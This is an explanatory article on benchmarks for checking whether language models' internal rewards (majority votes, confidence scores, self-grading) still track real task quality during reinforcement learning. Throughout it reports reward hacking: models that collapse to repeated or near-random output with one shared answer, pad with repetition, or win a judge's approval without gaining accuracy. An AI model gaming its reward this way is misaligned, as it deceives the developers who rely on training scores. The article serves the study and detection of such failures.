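# Benchmarks for testing whether a language model's internal rewards still track real task quality

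## What internal rewards are and what it means for them to track task quality

An internal reward is a training score computed from a language model's own outputs, probabilities, activations or judgements, without a reference answer. Examples include the agreement among several of the model's answers to one question, its confidence in its own wording, and the grade it gives its own essay. In 2025 several research groups reported that training on internal rewards made models better at mathematics, in some cases about as much as training against an answer key. But the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, and the score alone is not enough to detect this. A benchmark for internal rewards is a set of tasks, measurements and comparison runs that shows whether the answers are improving along with the score.

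### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. The model therefore gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and in reinforcement learning this rule is called a policy. In each round of training, the developer samples several answers to the same prompt, called rollouts, which together form a group. A reward function gives each rollout a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded rollouts more probable and the others less so.

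In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now the standard form for mathematics and code, the number comes from a checker that compares the final answer with a key or runs the program against tests. Most of the work on internal rewards keeps this machinery and changes only where the number comes from. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each rollout against its own group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, give its central quantity, the advantage of rollout i in a group of G, as

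A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 23 and four rollouts end in 391, 381, 381 and 401. Only 391 is correct, so the checker's rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, write the resulting update for one prompt x as

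g = Σ_i A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

Here π(y_i | x) is the probability of rollout y_i under the policy, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. GRPO also limits the size of each step, and many runs add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

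Only the relative differences between rewards within a group matter here. Adding ten to all four rewards, or doubling them, leaves the advantages unchanged. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, which Gupta and Joshi note is common even with a correct checker. The formula doesn't take into account where the rewards came from, and they also observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes.

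### Why developers want rewards without reference answers

Part of the reason is cost. An answer key for advanced mathematics takes expert labour, and a programming task needs a good test suite, as *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper adds that people may find it hard to evaluate future models at all. Thorough tests rarely exist for software agents, which work through long sequences of actions, according to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Creative writing and open-ended questions may have no single right answer, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats as the main obstacle to extending the mathematics recipe. A developer may also want to adapt a finished model to a new field where the only data are unlabelled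 questions.

These motives make benchmarks harder to build, because internal rewards are most attractive for tasks that have no answer key, and testing whether the rewards work requires an answer key or something nearly as good.

### Three families of internal reward

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training? (2026)* divides internal rewards into those that measure agreement across rollouts and those that measure the model's confidence. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning (2026)* uses a broader term, self-reward, which also includes a model's explicit evaluation of its own work. Together they give three families: majority-vote, certainty and self-judgement rewards.

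A majority-vote reward treats the group's most common final answer as if it were the key. If a_i is the final answer of rollout i, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise, then

â = the answer a that maximises Σ_i 1{a_i = a}

r_i = 1{a_i = â}

For the four rollouts above the vote goes to 381, and the advantages turn round:

| Final answer | True reward | Advantage | Majority-vote reward | Advantage |
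|---|---|---|---|---|
| 391 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| 381 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 381 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 401 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

The true reward is the best available score of what the developer wants from an answer, and it comes from a verifier that is not used in training. In this table, it is the checker's verdict. In this group, the vote lowers the probability of the only correct rollout.

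Most implementations of majority voting require only a plurality, such as two of four votes, but they differ in other ways. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision? (2026)* uses 16 rollouts for the vote but only the first eight in the advantage formula. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extra rollouts correct for unlucky sampling but don't help when the policy's most probable answer is wrong. The paper's bound for questions with two possible answers implies that if each rollout has a 30% chance of being right, a vote of 65 rollouts is wrong more than 99% of the time. Voting also requires answers short enough to match, which is a problem for code because two programs can do the same job with almost no lines in common.

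Certainty rewards need no votes and apply to text of any kind. Write T for the number of tokens in a rollout, p_t for the model's probability distribution at step t, V for the vocabulary and |V| for its size. Negative token entropy, which Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use as their only reward, is

r = −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

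It is highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step. The length-normalised log-probability looks only at the tokens y_t that the sampler drew:

r = (1/T) Σ_t log p_t(y_t) = (1/T) log π(y | x)

Self-certainty, the reward in the Intuitor method of Zhao and colleagues, measures how far each distribution lies from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token probability 1/|V|. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise:

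r = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t)

KL(U ‖ p) = Σ_v (1/|V|) log[(1/|V|) / p(v)] = −log|V| − (1/|V|) Σ_v log p(v)

We can check the signs with a uniform p. Every log p(v) then equals −log|V|, so the expression becomes −log|V| + log|V| = 0, as it should. Jin and colleagues define the reward correctly as KL(U ‖ p_t) but print its expansion with both signs reversed. A programmer who copied that expansion would reward the model for spreading out its probability.

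These scores can differ on which output is more certain. With a vocabulary of four tokens and natural logarithms, the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has entropy 0.94 and self-certainty 0.43, while (0.4, 0.4, 0.199, 0.001) has entropy 1.06 and self-certainty 1.20. Negative entropy ranks the first distribution higher, but self-certainty ranks the second higher because it weights all tokens equally and the logarithm of a very small probability dominates the sum. A result for one certainty reward is therefore weak evidence about another, although Jin and colleagues found that the four they trained on code ended up with similar results.

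The choice of tokens also matters. Prabhudesai and colleagues average entropy over the whole response, although in their data confidence in the last few tokens correlates best with accuracy. The entropy baseline in *Don't Peek at the Answer (2026)* covers only the final answer. Both methods are called entropy minimisation, so a benchmark entry has to include the exact formula and the tokens it covers.

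A self-judgement reward is the model's own verdict on its answer. The developer puts the answer into a new prompt that instructs the model to grade it or to choose between it and another answer. Yang and colleagues describe an early system of this type, Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model writes several answers and scores them. Training then uses the highest-scoring answer as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The grading instructions are part of the reward, so changing their wording changes the reward.

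Scores computed from hidden states, the vectors that each layer of a model produces on the way to the next token, are a borderline case of internal rewards. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged these vectors over each solution that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. A linear classifier using these averages told correct from incorrect solutions about 80% of the time, whichever layer the vectors came from. The model solves roughly half of such problems in one attempt, so always guessing the same label would score not much above 50%. Their final scorer, which takes a weighted average of a value for each token, needs no answer key when it scores a solution, but they had to fit it on solutions with correctness labels. They used it to pick the best of several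 answers, not to train the model.

### Four meanings of "tracks task quality"

A report that an internal reward works can mean any of four things.

1. Fixed-set ranking: on answers sampled once, the reward gives the better of two answers to the same prompt the higher score.
2. On-policy ranking: the reward still does this on fresh answers from the policy as training changes it.
3. True gain: training on the reward raises the true reward on tasks like the training tasks.
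4. Transfer: the gain carries over to tasks of another kind.

In fixed-set ranking, it matters most that the answers being compared are to the same prompt. A model might give a confidence score of 0.9 to every answer to easy questions and 0.1 to every answer to hard ones. If it gets 90% of the easy questions right and 10% of the hard ones, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless in GRPO, because all the answers in each group get the same reward. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the property that training needs "within-question discrimination" and report that confidence measures with good overall calibration often lack it.

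A reward that ranks a fixed set of outputs well may not keep doing so during training. Gupta and Joshi found that almost every published error rate for a checker comes from a fixed collection of outputs, while the outputs it checks in training keep changing. One study in their review tested a verifier that worked without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. The study involved no reinforcement learning, so it suggests that a checker could get worse as the policy improves but doesn't measure this. In November 2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards (2026)* reported that nobody had yet measured whether a reward stays calibrated on the policy's own shifting samples, and listed this as an open gap. Its own reward, which comes from a judge model, kept a stable gap to the truth throughout training, which shows that such stability is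 possible but not that it is common.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial (2026)* states the premise that raising a proxy reward should also raise the real one if the proxy is good. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a clear case where a proxy improved without a real gain. Qwen3 models learned to answer school arithmetic problems, with their reasoning suppressed, from a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy stayed at 0.20.

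The inference also fails in the other direction, because better answers after training do not prove that the reward distinguished good answers from bad ones. Gupta and Joshi review a run in which random rewards, which cannot rank answers by quality, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Majority voting falls between these cases. In Wilson and colleagues' first training batch, the vote was wrong on 76 of 256 prompts, but the expected update still pointed in the same direction as the one from true rewards. This agreement held at each checkpoint they examined, although training on true rewards produced better final results.

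Evidence for a true gain also depends on which questions the researchers test. Prabhudesai and colleagues show confidence and accuracy rising together, but they trained and tested on the same questions for four of their five benchmarks. The exception is GSM8K, a set of school word problems with separate training and test parts. All six of their models improved on it, but a reward for correct answer format alone did slightly better on three of them. Results also vary by model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics under both majority-vote and certainty rewards while its training reward went up.

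Published results on transfer to other domains conflict. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and then tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its score rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with self-certainty as the reward, but fell to 8.5% with rewards based on the answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the answer key did better, raising the score from 37.7% to 40.3%, while self-certainty raised it to only 37.9%. Jin and colleagues trained a small model on code and tested it on mathematics. The model already had extensive training in reasoning, and its certainty reward was based on the gap between the two most likely tokens. The share of 2024 AIME competition problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. The two studies differ in model, training domain and direction of transfer, so neither refutes the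 other. Together they show that gains in the training domain are not enough to predict transfer.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Most reward benchmarks test ranking on a fixed set of answers. In RewardBench, the best known, a reward model scores a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and the benchmark score is the share of pairs it orders correctly. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists many related benchmarks. RM-Bench rewrites answers in different styles to test whether length or formatting affects the score, ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the faulty step in a mathematical argument, and JudgeBench tests language-model judges on pairs whose correctness a program can check. A few, such as RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations, also relate benchmark scores to later results. Others, such as VerifyBench, compare verifiers.

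Fixed pairs of answers are better suited to testing a separate reward model than an internal reward. A majority vote cannot score two answers in isolation because it needs a whole group of answers from the current policy. A certainty reward can score text that another model wrote, but in training it scores only the policy's own text. Yang and colleagues therefore call for different audits, which compare confidence with correctness on checkable tasks and measure agreement across sample sizes, temperatures and shifts in the kind of question, with an external checker in every case.

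The evidence on the other three claims comes from training studies, each with its own logs. Jin and colleagues recorded accuracy, response length, entropy and repetition at intervals for one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Wilson and colleagues used a cleaner design, comparing two training runs that had the same starting point and prompts and differed only in the reward. Such logs are hard to combine. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Yang and colleagues complain that researchers seldom compare internal rewards with checker-based ones at equal compute, data and sampling budget.

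As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to test all four claims for internal rewards, at least in the preprint literature, where such work usually comes out first. Gupta and Joshi come closest with a proposed reporting protocol. Under it, researchers would publish the accuracy of both the rewards and the majority labels, the error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, a true reward logged beside the training reward, results from more than one model family, and a run with random rewards. The protocol doesn't include tasks, data splits or a rule for deciding when a reward has failed.

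## Why an internal reward can stop tracking quality

A benchmark has to catch a failure that usually comes late in training. Training on an internal reward raises the true reward for a few hundred steps, and then the true reward falls while the internal reward keeps rising. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, mostly from a competition training site. On three other sets of competition problems, the model at first improved about as fast as one trained on the answer key. Its accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600, then dropped just as the majority-vote reward jumped. By then the model was writing near-random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This behaviour maximizes the majority-vote reward, which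 depends only on whether the model's answers to a problem agree with each other.

### What a majority vote does to one prompt

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives the effect of one round of majority-vote training on a single prompt. The starting point is a standard objective, in which the new policy π should earn a high reward without moving far from the current policy π_k:

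maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_k)

The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has a known solution, in which the probability of each rollout grows with its reward:

π(y | x) = π_k(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. A majority-vote reward is 1 or 0, so the numerator multiplies rollouts with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the others alone. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then Z = p e^(1/β) + 1 − p, and the new probability is

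p' = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Put differently, each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). Suppose β = 1, the majority answer starts at 0.40 and the second most likely answer at 0.30:

| Rounds | Majority answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The formula does not include correctness. Three rounds raise accuracy from 40% to 93% if the most common answer is right, but cut it from 30% to 3% if the second most common answer is right. In the second case, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer rises from 6% to about 75%.

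The paper's convergence theorem extends this to many rounds, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability p. Then p approaches 1, with the gap 1 − p shrinking by a roughly constant factor each round. In the limit, the model gives only its first majority answer, and the different ways of reaching that answer keep their original relative probabilities.

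A real gradient step moves only part of the way to p'. The proof models this with a fraction s between 0 and 1:

p_next = p + s (p' − p)

With s = 0.1, the first round in the example takes p from 0.40 to only 0.42, whereas a full step would take it to 0.64. The theorem's factor for how much the gap shrinks, e^(−1/β), holds only for full steps. The main text's wording of the second assumption is also too weak, because a probability can rise forever and still level off below 1. The proof rules this out by requiring s to stay above some fixed minimum.

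The objective measures distance from the current policy, which changes every round. With β = 1, a penalty for distance from the starting model would instead hold the majority answer's probability at 0.64, however long training went on. Developers set such penalties far too low for this to help. At β = 0.005, the value the paper tried, e^(1/β) is e^200, so the limit is practically 1. In the experiment, that penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

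The paper tests both assumptions on four problems, training on each separately with 1,024 rollouts per step. The leading answer to each problem started with a probability of 7% to 15% and reached at least 98.5% by step 50, and the majority-vote answer never changed. But ordinary runs use far fewer rollouts, which makes the vote noisier. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a majority vote over eight rollouts with random tie-breaking picks the less likely one 29% of the time. The theorem therefore describes the average effect of training on a prompt where no answer dominates yet better than it describes any one run.

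### Training on single problems

The paper also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, with a separate run for each problem and 100 passes of eight rollouts per run. The reward was the length-normalised log-probability, so this experiment tests sharpening under a certainty reward rather than a vote-based one. The greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most probable token at every step, changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model only grew more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether right or wrong. The direction of change seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

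A model can also increase a certainty reward without improving its answer. One variant rewards the product of all token probabilities, which favours short outputs. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003. Models trained on this variant collapsed into very brief answers. Rewarding low average entropy instead favours long, repetitive outputs. If a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.06. Models trained on the entropy rewards padded their answers with repetition. Self-certainty degraded more slowly. The paper's general argument for sharpening doesn't fully cover it, because an unlikely output can also have token distributions far from uniform.

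But sharpening on each prompt separately can't be the whole explanation. An appendix to the same paper includes a run of TTRL, an early majority-vote method, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. If the model had simply settled on its first majority answer to every problem, it could not have beaten the original model's vote, which was right on 50.8% of problems with 1,024 rollouts each. The trained model averaged 68.1% on single answers, so some majorities must have changed from wrong to right, which contradicts the theorem's first assumption. Wilson and colleagues likewise found that wrong majorities on held-out problems became correct about three times as often as they would from resampling alone, and they argue that wrong votes largely cancel across a batch.

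The theorem also does not predict the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, in which accuracy fell towards zero and different problems ended up with the same answer. If each prompt kept its own first majority answer, accuracy would level off at the share of prompts whose first majority was correct. Both features of the collapse require some interaction between prompts.

### Why the number of problems matters

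The clearest evidence of such an interaction comes from varying the size of the training set. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the smallest run went through its problems 600 times and the largest just over once. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while all runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. The paper repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the 32-problem runs never collapsed while the 512-problem runs always did.

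The 32-problem model's answers came to agree almost completely with one another while its true reward stayed high, so a majority-vote reward close to 1 isn't in itself a sign of failure. The paper suggests that training on a small set changes the model only locally. As evidence, it gives the KL divergence from the starting model, which after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This evidence is weak because a factor of two is small next to the difference in outcome, and because the divergence was measured on the training problems, while the explanation is about how the model changes on other inputs.

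The authors then chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong but received more than 40% of 64 votes. During training, the majority answer was correct on one or two problems at a few early steps and on none after step 100. Scores on AIME 2024 and on the 2023 AMC, an easier competition, still rose a little. A small run can therefore be stable, and even improve scores on other tests, when its reward is wrong on nearly every training problem.

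Another experiment compared training on the full DAPO set with test-time training, which adapts a model to the unlabelled questions it has to answer. The test-time run used the 40 AMC problems, all of them in every batch. Its true reward and majority-vote reward rose together and levelled off, and accuracy improved on both AMC and AIME 2024. Performance in the DAPO run rose and then fell, as usual. Only the AIME result is held-out evidence, because the AMC problems were used for both training and testing.

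Shafayat and colleagues have a simpler explanation for this stability. Once all rollouts for a problem agree, their advantages are zero and the problem no longer contributes to the update. In a set of a few dozen problems, this soon happens to all of them and training nearly stops, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, adds a reason why undecided problems should drag each other towards one answer. In this model, N problems have two possible answers each. The log-odds z_i of the first answer to problem i have a part of their own and a part that all problems share:

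z_i = u_i + λv

The shared parameter v could stand for a preference for a certain number or answer format, and λ is the strength of the coupling. If p is the probability of the first answer, training on a vote of three rollouts pushes the log-odds on average by F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is always towards the current majority. With learning rate η, the log-odds change at the rate

dz_i/dt = (η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems)

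The first term is ordinary sharpening, and it slows down as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the updates. The second term doesn't slow down, because every update moves v, whichever problem it comes from. If half the problems lean each way, the average starts near zero, but sampling noise tips it slightly to one side. This imbalance grows as long as enough problems are undecided. With three rollouts, a problem is undecided when p is between 0.21 and 0.79. With more problems, sharpening takes longer and the imbalance has more time to grow. Above a critical N, every problem ends with the same answer. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and majority answers starting at 62%, the critical N was about 536. It is close to 512 only by coincidence, since λ was a free choice and the critical N is roughly proportional to 1/λ².

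Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer that compares the sums of two sets of three digits. A version whose architecture removed the shared direction never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias back. The quantitative predictions were less accurate. One network was predicted to be safe because it had almost no undecided problems at the start, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the critical number for a real one is unknown.

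*Don't Peek at the Answer* provides independent evidence that answers converge across problems. It counted the distinct final answers in each training batch and found that the count fell as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave one answer across whole batches. The paper attributes this to updates that act directly on the answer tokens. Training stayed stable with the paper's own method, which excludes those tokens from the gradient. But the method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with the share of rollouts that give the same answer, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the cause.

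A loss of variety is a useful warning sign, but a model can fail without it. When Ding added a bonus that kept the two answers balanced across problems, the small Transformer stopped giving the same answer everywhere. Its accuracy still fell to chance, because its answers followed a different pattern unrelated to the task.

A benchmark run on a small training set can therefore miss the failure. With 100 problems, training could look stable and show some transfer, even with a reward that fails at 512 problems. Running more seeds would not reveal this, because the small runs were stable in every seed. The benchmark should train the model on as many problems as the developer intends to use, or at several sizes up to that number, and continue well past the first peak in accuracy. A few dozen problems are enough only if the developer plans test-time training on sets of that size.

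### Is collapse inevitable?

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* concludes that internal rewards always rise and then fall, and that the starting model, not engineering choices, determines when. The authors varied temperature, mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts, and training collapsed at around 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. It collapsed sooner with more rollouts, although they make the vote more reliable. This is good evidence about those four settings, but it doesn't cover every possible change to the reward or the data.

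In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) study one such change. They define exploration as anything a developer adds to the reward or the loss to stop the policy from settling on a single answer, and collapse as one answer taking nearly all the probability for a problem. Collapse can happen without any fall in the true reward. They analyze a single problem and find three regimes, which depend on the strength c of the exploration term. When c is below a lower boundary, only policies concentrated on one answer are stable. When c is above an upper boundary, only policies spread over many answers are stable. Between the two boundaries, the outcome depends on where the policy starts.

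For one simple case they find exact boundaries. The reward is the probability that another rollout agrees, and the exploration term pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all n answers. The boundaries are then 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers. Between them, a policy whose leading answer has probability M below one half stays spread out only if

c > n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

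when the other answers are equally likely. For M = 0.40 and ten answers, c has to exceed 0.27. But the policy then drifts to equal probabilities, which amounts to guessing.

A bonus for rare answers is more practical. It adds −c log(share of the group giving this answer) to each rollout's reward. If all but one of G rollouts agree, the majority rollouts each score 1 − c log((G − 1)/G) and the odd one scores c log G. The odd one scores higher only when c exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight. This threshold applies if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the developer adds it afterwards, c has to be two to three times as large.

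These analyses also help explain why the four settings made so little difference. In the single-problem model, temperature changes how fast the policy concentrates but not whether it does. The usual KL penalty in TTRL, 0.001, is far below the strength needed, although Hwang and Hwang warn that this comparison is rough.

They tested the bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Training lasted 200 steps with groups of eight. Without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the initially undecided problems ended with at least 95% of samples on one answer. With a bonus of 0.6 before the division, at most 2% did. The same bonus after the division left 62% to 77% concentrated. The effect on quality was mixed:

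| | Before training | Vote only | Vote and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers correct | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved correct answers that the vote would have removed, but it lost almost all of the gain in single-answer accuracy. When a separate model chose among 32 answers, the untrained model did best. Exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because in the single-problem analysis it never changes which answer is most likely.

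The result shows that enough exploration can stop a policy from concentrating, but not that it prevents the late fall in true reward. That fall had not happened in these runs, since the concentrated ones had the higher single-answer accuracy. The runs also used only 128 problems, and the dataset-size experiment found no reward hacking at that size, although with a different model and settings. Showing that an exploration bonus prevents the fall would take a longer run on a much larger set.

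The choice of training problems also affects whether reward hacking appears. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO and trained for three passes, or about 1,090 steps, well past the point where training on the full set had failed. Reward hacking did not appear, and accuracy came close to that of training on the full set with the answer key. This worked whether they picked the easy problems by the starting model's accuracy, which requires an answer key, or by the share of its answers that agreed with the majority, which doesn't. The easy third contains about 5,800 problems, so the limit of a few hundred problems in the other study doesn't apply to every model and every mix of problems.

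This fits Ding's account, in which problems the model answers confidently dampen a shared drift. The effect also depends on large majorities being mostly correct, though they were wrong on 32 problems. In a field where the model is confidently mistaken, choosing problems by agreement would select its mistakes. Shafayat and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, and three passes are too few to show whether the failure would eventually occur.

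Another remedy is to take the majority vote once, from the starting model, and keep those labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable and about as accurate. Fixed labels satisfy the theorem's first assumption, so sharpening towards the first majority is apparently not enough to cause collapse. But fixed labels are not always safe. In one extreme test from the convergence theorem paper, rollouts for 1,024 prompts were sampled once and reused for 1,024 updates, and accuracy on three competition sets fell to zero. The main difference is probably that Shafayat and colleagues kept drawing fresh rollouts from the current policy.

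The simplest protection is to stop training when accuracy peaks. In the DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, and 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170 with correct answers, was enough to find that step. Early stopping therefore needs only a few labels, but they must come from a source other than the model.

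## Choosing a held-out verifier

Labels have to come from outside the model because training logs cannot replace them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. They compare a case where all accepted answers are correct with one where some are wrong, but the verdicts are the same. Training then produces the same answers, rewards and gradients in both cases, so an alarm that uses only these logs will go off equally often in each, however much the developer records. The argument also applies to internal rewards, which likewise contain no information about correctness.

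The proof allows for every way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong, but a developer can usually rule some out, for instance by knowing that the problems in a batch rarely all have the same answer. Such knowledge only catches crude failures. To catch the rest, a benchmark needs a held-out verifier, which is used only to measure the true reward and never in training.

### What "held out" requires

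A verifier that supplies part of the reward no longer reliably measures the result. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed set of such answers, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 68% to 73%, and its recall (the share of correct answers accepted) from 49% to 62%. They then used it in the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B. After about 450 iterations the training reward rose sharply, but the reward from GPT-4o, which graded answers to 1,000 sampled problems at each checkpoint, did not. Accuracy then fell. Training stayed stable with the original small model in the reward, even though that model had scored lower on the fixed set. The researchers could see the failure only because GPT-4o was outside the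 training loop.

Developers must not use the held-out verifier to choose a checkpoint either. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a developer scores each on a different sample of 170 problems. Each score has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 57% on average. The developer would report a seven-point gain that doesn't exist. Early stopping with a few labelled problems is still a sensible way to train, but those labels are then part of the training method, and the benchmark needs other problems for the final evaluation.

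A less obvious link between the reward and the verifier is shared answer-extraction code. A majority vote needs code to find the final answer in each rollout, and reusing that code for grading is convenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which the extraction method alone shifted MATH scores by up to 10 points. Suppose the policy is right on 60% of problems, but the parser misses a tenth of its correct answers because they are outside the expected box. If training teaches the policy to use the box, measured accuracy rises from 54% to 60% with no change in mathematical ability. With a separate parser that accepts several formats, measured accuracy would not rise.

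To be independent, a judge must also come from a different model family than the policy. Models in the same family usually share much of their training data, so the judge may accept a wrong answer for the same reason the policy produced it. If the reward is the policy's own judgement of its answers, using a judge from the same family would come close to checking the reward against itself.

### Answer checkers

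An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. It usually errs by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured this without human graders by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. If the checker rejects one of these rewrites, the rejection must be a false negative.

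Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. The comparison is imperfect because Xin scored each configuration only on the answer forms it supports, and 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. On answers from real datasets, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%. Two of the configurations, both from the math-verify library, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in math-verify's default configuration. A developer could fix most of these with a few lines of code once an audit had revealed them.

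One configuration never rejected an equivalent answer that it managed to evaluate, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of inputs. A grading script that records a crash as a wrong answer turns a software fault into a false negative, so the benchmark should count missing verdicts separately. The same configuration also accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance was 0.01% of the reference. This wouldn't matter for AIME, where answers don't exceed 999, but it would for a counting problem with a large integer answer.

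Models don't produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions, so these acceptance rates are not error rates on real outputs. To estimate those error rates, Huang and colleagues sampled 8,000 answers from four models on four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label them using the reference answers. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a subset of 200. On answers from the strongest model, three popular checkers had a precision above 99% but an average recall of only 86%, so they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset and was lower on answers from stronger models. It is lower still on general science questions, where Gupta and Joshi report 35% to 58% for rule-based checkers.

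Such errors can change the result of a comparison. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with a rule-based checker as the reward and once with a hybrid, in which a small model reviewed the checker's rejections. They then graded both on Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems:

| Training reward | Score from a rule-based grader | Score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 37.5% | 53.3% |
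| Hybrid | 41.2% | 50.0% |

Which of the two models scores higher depends on the grader. Minerva Math has only 272 problems, so differences of three or four points between models are within sampling error. But changing the grader moved one score by 16 points and the other by 9, more than many published gains from internal rewards.

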